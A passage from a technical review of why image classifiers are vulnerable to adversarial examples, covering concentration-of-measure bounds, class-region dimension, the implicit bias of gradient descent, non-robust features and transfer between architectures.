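| ResynthDB (synthetic images) | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

At 64 pixels on a side, the average VegSeed class fits in a volume of $e^{-1.82 \times 12{,}288}$, or about $e^{-22{,}000}$. Its density must therefore reach at least $e^{22{,}000}$ somewhere. With this value of *U*, the lower bound on the probability falls from 1 − 0.003 to 1 − 0.003 × $e^{22{,}000}$. This is far below zero, and a probability can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing.

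The theorem applies to these classes only when the attacker may change a picture by more than erasing it would. The exponential terms balance only when $\pi\gamma$ reaches $\lambda$, which for VegSeed means a mean squared change of about 0.58. Replacing a picture with a uniform grey rectangle changes each value by at most 0.5, so the mean squared change is at most 0.25.

The measurements are rough. Each VegSeed class has only 300 original photographs, and the calculation needs more pictures than dimensions, so the experimenters made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by rotating, cropping, filtering and so on. At 96 pixels, the roughly 30,000 pictures per class barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions. At 32 pixels, they outnumber the dimensions ten to one. The thinner sampling at larger image sizes may explain part of the rise in $\lambda$. But for the bound to be informative at $\gamma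 = 0.0001$, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.0003, and no plausible measurement error is large enough to account for the difference.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the problem. They suggested that if a class lies on a thin surface with no volume, an attacker could first add a little random noise to every value. This gives the class some volume, and the theorem would then apply to the noisy pictures. In practice this does not help much, because for a class of very few dimensions, noise of up to 0.01 in either direction produces a volume of roughly $e^{-3.9d}$, which is still far too small.

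They also concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the data's distribution rather than its dimension. They proved that copying pixels does not change the best achievable robustness per pixel value, since a classifier can average the copies. Experiments with networks adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, agreed with this result.

A comparison between data sets supports the same conclusion. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 under both standard and adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers *U*. But they did not measure *U*, and the strong contrast between the white strokes and the black background may also put the digit classes farther apart.

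Human vision gives another reason to doubt that the premises hold for photographs. The cube theorem covers every classifier, including a person. If it applied to photographs at $\gamma = 0.0001$, nearly every photograph would be two or three 8-bit steps per value away from one that people would label differently. But perturbations that fool networks generally leave people's answers unchanged. This suggests that the classes people recognise are farther apart than the theorem would allow, though it doesn't prove that people are robust, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a human visual system and attack it directly.

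### Why small volume does not settle the matter

The two spheres that Gilmer and colleagues used have no volume in 500-dimensional space, so their *U* is infinite and the cube theorem is uninformative. But for a classifier with a 1% error rate, most points are within about 0.1 of a misclassified point. The small volume of photographs therefore makes the cube theorem uninformative, but it doesn't rule out concentration within the set of photographs.

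A more relevant measure is how far mistakes can lie from typical pictures under the data's own distribution. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the sphere result to several other distributions, including normally distributed clusters that vary more in some directions than in others. For such a cluster, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ times the standard deviation in the widest direction.

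The number of directions in which the data vary then matters more than the input dimension. If a cluster varies equally in all 3,072 directions and the error rate is 1%, the limit is 2.33/55, or about 4% of the typical distance from the cluster's centre to its members. If the cluster varies equally in only ten directions, the limit is 2.33/3.16, or 74% of that distance, which is too large a perturbation to be adversarial in any useful sense.

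Gilmer and colleagues tried a similar calculation on real digits. They looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST but lies as far as possible from the other digits, and placed it at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The average $\ell_2$ distance to this set was 6.59. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance to its nearest mistakes was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits allows mistakes to be about five times farther away than the network's, at a slightly higher error rate.

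They also placed a set at one end of a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The set contained 0.01% of the digits, but the digits were on average 0.084 away from it. A classifier can thus be very accurate and still have mistakes next to nearly every picture, if those mistakes lie in directions in which the data barely vary. Why training would produce such mistakes is a separate question from whether they are unavoidable.

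Three later studies, by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Evans and others, estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly from the pictures. This answers the objection about volume because it doesn't assume that the pictures fill the cube. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these studies used only small pictures and did not measure how concentration changes when the same scenes are shown at higher resolution. The link with input dimension therefore remains untested.

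*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoided the same assumption by supposing instead that the data come from a smooth generative model. The model turns a list of *k* random numbers into a picture, and a small change to the list makes only a small change to the picture. If the numbers follow a standard normal distribution, concentration holds among the lists, and smoothness extends it to the pictures for any classifier.

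How serious this is depends on *k*, the length of each list. Under the normal distribution, at least 95% of lists lie within 1.64 of any set that has half the probability. Two unrelated lists are typically $\sqrt{2k}$ apart, so a step of 1.64 is about 2% of that distance for lists of 3,000 random numbers and 26% for lists of 20. If distances between pictures are roughly proportional to distances between lists, the result is worrying only for pictures that vary in many independent ways.

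Smoothness is also a strong assumption. A smooth model can only turn a cat into a dog by passing through every intermediate picture, so it leaves no gap between the classes. Real photographs may have such a gap, where a classifier could put its boundary. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the high-dimensional bounds as a warning about geometry, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. That seems right for the digits, where a measured alternative exists. It is likely but less certain for photographs, because nobody has measured how far apart the classes are.

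### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attributed adversarial examples to the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. Photographs of cats occupy few dimensions, but a network also assigns the label "cat" to vast numbers of inputs that look nothing like cats. If these inputs extend through most of the input space, a photograph of a dog will have some of them nearby.

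Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 0.9, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

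They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal components:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. This is less than the 3 that equal variances would give, because most of the variation lies in one of the three directions.

The *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each sample and its two closest neighbours. In *m* dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $2^{-m}$, which is one in two on a line, one in four on a flat surface and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method fits *m* to the observed ratios of the two distances. The number of samples required grows exponentially with *m*, so the results for high-dimensional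 sets are only lower bounds.

| Inputs | Input dimension | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
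| Class region of a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

CLIP gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures that its image encoder matched closely with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and found a participation ratio above 135,000. A string of random letters gave about the same figure as real phrases. All the samples looked like noise to a person.

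The low figure for photographs also weakens the concentration argument. If a normally distributed cluster has a participation ratio of 10, at least a tenth of its variance lies in its widest direction. Concentration therefore allows mistakes to be at least as far away as in the ten-direction example, so it is unlikely to force mistakes close to the photographs.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as an ellipsoid of *m* dimensions, placed at random in a space of *d* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

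$$\frac{d-m}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{m}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two independent random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds this amount, because the ellipsoid cannot extend towards the point in that direction. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point in its own dimensions.

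For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, compared with 512 between two random points. A change of 8/255 to every value, the largest that standard CIFAR-10 tests allow, has a squared $\ell_2$ norm of only 3, so an ordinary attack could not cover even the shorter distance. The model explains why dimension could affect distance, but not the size of real adversarial perturbations.

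High dimension also does not guarantee that a region is close to most pictures. A ball with a radius of 0.001 has a participation ratio of 3,072 because it extends equally in all directions, but it is far from almost every picture. The ellipsoid comes close to random points because it has large radii as well as high dimension. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of the standard network's region.

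### The comparison of 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Networks with higher published robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 had class regions of lower dimension, and random pictures were farther from those regions. The squared distance was close to zero for the standard network and about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

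Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 43% still looked like noise for every class, while those from a network with 71% included recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The regions that produced these recognisable images had participation ratios between 80 and 140, so they still had many more dimensions than the photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues interpret the high dimension as the cause of adversarial examples, but their sampling method makes this hard to establish. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the true value of 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's figure of 3,060 is almost the same. If a tiny step is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, every sample remains close to its random starting point, and the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. A robust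 network requires longer steps, which can move the samples towards shared patterns and lower their dimension.

The correlation could therefore arise because both measurements reflect how far an input must move to change the network's answer. The same applies to the correlation between dimension and distance. Salvatore and colleagues found similar distances when they started from photographs instead of noise. This addresses the concern that noise is unrepresentative, but the distance from a photograph to another class is nearly a definition of robustness, so it cannot be independent evidence of a cause.

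The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%. Reaching 0.9 may therefore require a larger change for a robust network simply because its scores are on a smaller scale. Rescaling a network's scores changes its confident regions without changing its adversarial examples.

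Strictly speaking, the regions of all 18 networks probably have the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an input has a probability above 0.9, every input close enough to it does too. The measured differences are in how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions, which depends on the sampling method as well as the network.

A more direct test would train a network to have low-dimensional class regions, without using adversarial examples, and then attack it. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. An increase in robustness would be good evidence for the causal interpretation, provided the dimension was measured with a sampling method less closely tied to the attack.

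The comparison counts against any explanation based on input dimension alone. All 18 networks receive the same 3,072 values and classify the same photographs, yet their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to more than 70%. Since the geometry of the data is the same for all of them, the differences must come from their training and architecture.

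## How training produces fragile networks when robust ones exist

A network with many weights can usually fit its training pictures in many ways, some far more robust than others. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers call this tendency the *implicit bias* of training. Since 2022 they have proved, for several kinds of artificial data, that standard training produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists with the same architecture and number of inputs. If the same happens with photographs, neither architecture nor input dimension alone can explain adversarial examples.

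### Directions in which the data do not vary

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign gives the category:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x).$$

For any training picture $x$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights $w_j$ is a multiple of $x$, so training changes $w_j$ only by adding multiples of training pictures. If a pixel is zero in every training picture, the weights on that pixel never change. More generally, the part of $w_j$ at right angles to all the training pictures keeps its random starting value.

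These leftover weights do not affect the score of an ordinary picture, which contains nothing in those directions, but an attacker can change the score by adding something there. When pictures are enlarged by copying pixels, the random differences between the weights on copies of the same pixel are leftovers. For CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 pixels on a side, 98% of the directions are unused.

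Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how steep the leftovers make the network. They assumed that the data leave $s$ of the $d$ directions unused and that the hidden weights start with variance $1/d$. Training changes only the hidden weights, while the output weights stay at $\pm 1/\sqrt{h}$. If a picture activates $a$ of the $h$ neurons, the part of the score's gradient in the unused directions has a typical length of

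$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{h} \cdot \frac{s}{d}}.$$

The leftover part of each neuron's weights has an average squared length of $s/d$, and the output weight divides this by $h$. The leftovers of different neurons are independent, so their average squared lengths add up over the $a$ active neurons. The theorem guarantees at least 71% of the typical length with probability at least $1 - e^{-s/16}$.

For the enlarged pictures, with half of the neurons active, the gradient has a typical length of 0.7. If the score is 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 7. The picture has a length of 443 if its values have a typical size of 1. More training would raise the score only slowly, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the score rises. A gradient of constant length spread over *d* values has an $\ell_1$ norm that grows as $\sqrt{d}$,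 so in this setting the square-root rule still holds after training.

A steep gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that moving along one direction, built from the leftovers of all the neurons, can flip the label of any picture in the data's subspace. The bound is loose. In the example above, it guarantees only a perturbation shorter than about 228, half the length of the picture, and it applies only to networks with up to about 260 hidden neurons. They attribute the width limit to their proof technique.

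Two simple changes to training reduce the leftover weights in the unused directions. The first is to start with smaller weights. If the starting variance is $1/(2d^2)$ instead of $1/d$, the gradient in those directions is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and an attacker who uses only those directions needs a perturbation with about the same norm as the image. The second is to penalize the squared weights, which multiplies the leftover weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, both common choices, halving them takes about 14,000 steps. For 3,072 inputs, shrinking them to match the smaller starting weights takes about 87,000 steps.

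Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks in the unused directions, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the data's own directions. This is good evidence that leftover starting weights cause much of the vulnerability on such data, even in networks deeper than the two-layer ones the theorem covers.

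Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance, so the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. Weights in those directions receive only a weak gradient, so they may stay close to their starting values in a training run of ordinary length, but the theorem does not cover this case. Melamed and colleagues also left open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface.

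### The gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that leftovers cannot be the main cause. If training continues indefinitely, the trained part of the weights grows without bound and the leftovers become negligible. They conceded that leftovers can still matter in practice because training always stops. This seems important because the loss gradient almost vanishes long before training reaches that limit.

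One proposed explanation is that the network learns from faint patterns outside the data's main directions. The data form clusters that vary in *r* directions, where *r* is the intrinsic dimension, within a space of *d* dimensions. Each cluster has its own small random offset that affects all *d* input values, a little like the faint fixed pattern a camera leaves on all its photographs. The network uses these offsets because they help identify the clusters, so an attacker can fool it by imitating the offsets of the wrong class.

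Haldar and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer at the limit of training. If the intrinsic dimension and the total length of each offset stay fixed while *d* grows, the $\ell_2$ perturbation that suffices outside the data's main directions levels off. The largest change to any single value falls towards zero, roughly as $\sqrt{\log d / d}$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square-root rule again, but here it depends on the data having low intrinsic dimension.

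In simulations, they separated the effect of this gap from that of the input dimension. With *d* fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose, which *d* alone would not explain. Smaller starting weights and weight penalties helped only slightly. This fits the theory, because both shrink leftovers but not weights the network has learned from the offsets.

Their evidence from real pictures is less specific. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits increases *d* without changing the distance between any two pictures, and wider borders made convolutional networks easier to fool under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. However, the border is the same in every picture, so it cannot contain offsets that differ between clusters. Weights left over from initialization seem a more likely cause here.

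Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels on a side. Accuracy was about 99%, and vulnerability to $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose with resolution. The number of input values rose 25-fold, while the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The gap between input and intrinsic dimension therefore grew along with the input dimension, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters.

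### The preference for large margins

Training also has preferences in the directions where the data do vary. With the logistic loss, it never quite finishes, because larger scores always lower the loss a little further. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, showed where this process leads for a broad class of ReLU networks. They assumed infinitely small training steps and a network that comes to classify all its training examples correctly. The relative sizes of the weights then settle at a stationary point of the problem

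$$\min_{\theta} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases and the label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Training thus favours networks that reach a given margin with small weights, although the stationary point need not be the true minimum.

For a linear classifier, this preference for small weights is good for robustness. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) recounts that gradient descent in this case converges in direction to the largest-margin solution, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In a network with a hidden layer, having small weights is no longer equivalent to having a distant boundary.

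Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrated the difference with *d* training examples. Example *i* has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in position *i* and zero everywhere else, and half of the examples have a positive label. A robust network uses one neuron per example. The neuron for example $x_j$ has weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 for that example and stays well below its threshold for the others. No perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$ can flip a label, which is about 28 for 3,072 inputs.

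A second network has weights $x_j/d$ and no biases. Its weights are smaller but give the training examples the same scores, so the preference for small weights favours it. But each example now leaves all the other neurons exactly at their thresholds. An attacker who starts from a positive example adds $4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.07, in each position that belongs to a negative example. This switches on 1,536 neurons, which together lower the score from 1 to −1. The perturbation's length is only 2.8 and does not depend on *d*.

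Their theorem covers more general data and every stationary point that training might reach. The examples have length $\sqrt{d}$, and no two of them may be strongly correlated. If *p* is the largest inner product between two examples, the number of examples *n* can be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$. For 3,072 inputs and examples at right angles to each other, this limit is 1,024. If each label applies to a fixed share of the examples, a perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ can flip the network's label for any example. A network with at least one neuron per example can withstand perturbations as long as a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{d}$, but training reaches a fragile network regardless of the starting weights and the width of the hidden layer.

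In experiments with random points, Vardi and colleagues found similar results with many more examples than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the training examples had margins close to the smallest, and a small perturbation along a single direction was enough to flip the classification of all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Training also continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far beyond ordinary practice.

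*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training examples to new ones. Its data consist of *k* clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and lie nearly at right angles to each other, and the training set can be large. The paper proves that the trained network classifies almost every new example correctly, but that a perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the classification of almost every one. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$.

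The robust network responds to each example with a single neuron, so only changes along one cluster's direction affect its score. The trained network behaves more like a linear classifier that adds up evidence for all *k* clusters. An attacker can make a small change along each of the *k* directions, and the effects accumulate.

The preference for large margins, unlike the leftover weights, does not imply that vulnerability grows with image size. The perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the example's length, so the typical change per value depends on the number of clusters, $k$, but not on *d*. Enlarging pictures by copying pixels does not create new clusters. The preference for large margins can therefore explain why a trained network is fragile, but not why vulnerability rose with $\sqrt{d}$ in the copying experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Leftover weights are a better candidate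 explanation for that rise.

The conditions on the data are also strict. Suppose the cluster centres are exactly at right angles and each cluster has a radius of about 1. For CIFAR-10 pictures, where the centres have length 55, the theorem then allows at most nine clusters. Ignoring constants, the perturbation would be a third of the example's length, too large to count as adversarial. With 196,608 input dimensions, the limit rises to about 395 clusters and the perturbation falls to about 5% of the length.

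Neither theorem covers deeper networks. The result on large margins extends to many of them, but the proofs that the resulting solutions are fragile rely on the network having one hidden layer. Frei and colleagues' theorem covers test data, but only if it comes from the same artificial clusters as the training data.

### How the activation changes the outcome

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, in this situation, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of several cluster centres, although the network could recognise each cluster separately. The average is enough to classify clean data, so training on the labels doesn't push the network to separate the clusters. The researchers observed similar averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argued that more detailed labels can make networks more robust.

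Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation instead of the labels. They replaced each neuron's ReLU output with

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}}.$$

If *p* is 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. For a larger *p* and an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the $(p-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With *p* equal to 3, a neuron whose weights are at 45 degrees to the input gives half the ordinary ReLU output.

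The change affects which direction a neuron moves early in training. Suppose its weights have a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster centre and 0.3 with another of the same class. Under ReLU, both centres pull equally hard, so the neuron moves towards their average. With *p* = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine, so the nearer centre pulls four times as hard and the neuron tends to specialise in that cluster.

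The specialised network is much more robust than the averaging network when there are many clusters. If the $k$ cluster centres have length 1 and there is little noise within each cluster, a perturbation slightly longer than $1/\sqrt{k}$ fools the averaging network, while the specialised network withstands perturbations of almost $\sqrt{2}/2$. For 100 clusters, these limits are 0.1 and 0.71. No classifier could do better than 0.71, because centres with opposite labels are only $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

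In 2024 it was still a conjecture that training would reach these two networks. Min and Vidal had proved only how neurons change direction early in training, and only when the training data are the exact cluster centres. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, training with each activation ended close to the network predicted for it. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that standard training with the new activation finds an optimally robust classifier without adversarial examples when the data come from Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other.

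Architecture therefore matters in this setting, because changing the activation changes the solution that the same training method reaches. Frei and colleagues constructed a robust network from ordinary ReLUs, using negative biases to keep neurons off for the wrong clusters, but standard training does not reach it.

The evidence from real data is encouraging but limited. In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using ordinary starting weights and the Adam optimiser. Larger values of *p* gave higher robust accuracy under an iterated $\ell_\infty$ attack and slightly better clean accuracy. The neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Larger values of *p* also improved robustness when the networks had to identify the digit itself, a task without the hidden clusters that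 the theory assumes.

High powers flatten a neuron's response near zero, which could hide gradients from an attacker, although Min and Vidal did try several types of attack on the digit task. The activation also improved robustness on photographs of objects from Caltech256, but a fixed ResNet-152 first converted the photographs into features, and only the small classifier on top used the new activation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a deep network would behave if it used the activation throughout.

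### Deeper networks and attention

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, obtained results for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, but they considered an easier problem, the average change in the output under a random perturbation. An attacker's perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ length typically changes the output about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much. Their results for deep networks also assume "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

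With He initialisation, *L* layers of width *h* and *o* outputs, they bounded the average change per unit of perturbation by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 h}{d}}\; e^{-h/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

As the width increases, the first term rises until $h = L^3/2$, which is 500 neurons for ten layers, and then falls towards zero. At a width of 10,000, with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the first term is about 0.003 and the second is 0.057. The second term does not depend on depth or width, which agrees with the path count for random weights.

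Zhu and colleagues concluded that depth harms robustness under He initialisation. This applies mainly to narrower networks, where the formula's first term dominates. Even there, the formula gives only an upper bound, which can rise with depth even if vulnerability does not.

They reached the opposite conclusion for LeCun initialisation, which gives the weights half the variance. Each additional layer then multiplies the bound by about 0.71. But before training, each layer also shrinks the scores by about the same factor, so part of the apparent benefit may come from the smaller scores.

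When they don't assume lazy training, their results cover only early training in networks with one hidden layer. In this setting, a wider layer improved the bound on average robustness. Vardi and colleagues found no effect of width, but they studied deliberately chosen perturbations after very long training, so the two findings are compatible.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that infer how to classify a new input from labelled examples. One theorem shows that adversarially training only the last layer of a two-layer model leads to an optimally robust solution on Gaussian clusters. Because the theorem covers only adversarial training, it leaves open whether standard training would lead a transformer to a fragile solution.

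Photographs do not form neat clusters at right angles in pixel space, but their features inside a trained network may come closer. Min and Vidal found that the ResNet-152 features of Caltech256 photographs clustered by class. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters of this kind to seek robustness guarantees for networks that have already learned their features from real data.

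## Whether the same perturbations fool different architectures

A perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images. Researchers call this transfer. If different architectures fail on the same perturbation, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the task.

Random weights cannot make the same perturbations fool different networks. The square-root theorem implies that two untrained networks have gradients of similar size, but the directions are unrelated. With 3,072 inputs, the gradients of two networks with independent random weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A perturbation matched to one network therefore changes the other's output only about 2% as much as a perturbation matched to the other would. Starting weights that training leaves unchanged cannot produce transfer either,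 for the same reason. Both mechanisms can make every architecture fragile, but not to the same perturbations, so strong transfer suggests a cause in what the networks learned.

Even perfect transfer would not show that two networks are equally vulnerable. Suppose moving a cat picture in one direction changes network A's answer once each value has shifted by 1/255, and network B's once each has shifted by 6/255. With a budget of 8/255, the same perturbation fools both, although fooling B takes six times the change.

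### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced both vulnerability and transfer to patterns in the data. In their framework a feature is any function $f$ of the picture, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

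$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. The feature helps to predict the class of an ordinary picture, but an attacker can make it point the wrong way.

Suppose cat photographs contain a faint fixed pattern of +0.002 and −0.002 across their 3,072 values, dog photographs contain the reverse pattern, and each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that sums the values, with signs matched to the pattern, is right 87% of the time. An attacker who changes each value by 0.004 can turn one pattern into the other, which cuts accuracy to 13%. With 64 times as many values, a pattern one eighth as strong would be equally informative, and a change one eighth as large would reverse it. Non-robust features can therefore produce the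 square-root rule from the data alone, at least when the noise in each value is independent. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, so adding pixels would increase the usefulness of faint patterns by less than in this example.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training picture until a standard ResNet-50 favoured a chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a cat could be labelled "ship". On CIFAR-10, they limited each perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5, or about two 8-bit steps per value. They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

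| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test because every cat in it is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call clean cats deer and almost never be right. The new network gave such shifted answers on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and correct answers on 43.7%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, 65.5% of the answers were shifted and 5.8% were correct. The standard network's perturbations evidently contained information about the classes that the other perturbations lacked.

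Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on this set gave 48% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, compared with 4% on the original images. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the data. This is good evidence that changing the data can change vulnerability without changing the architecture or the training rule.

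Transfer did vary with architecture. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures made with the ResNet-50. Among ordinarily trained networks, the ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. They concluded that perturbations transfer when two networks learn similar non-robust features. Five architectures make a small sample, though, and the result also implies that architecture influences which features a network learns.

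### Objections to the experiment

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are quirks of one classifier and not properties of the data. He constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and a new network could not learn the classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out other causes, and argued that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable until training discourages their use. They also counted Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were the same ones the new network could not learn from. The two positions are compatible, and together they mean that weak transfer is no sign of robustness, because a network can have many adversarial examples that are specific to it.

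Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust cues. He estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-class version. This fits a control by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trained on perturbations from the adversarially trained network, with random classes, classified 25.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. In the next-class version, relying on the visible animal leads to wrong answers, so faint traces less plausibly explain the 43.7%.

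Another objection is that the new network in the relabelling experiment may partly be copying the old one, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about patterns in the photographs themselves. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. He argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. The line between robust and non-robust features may also be less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

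### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

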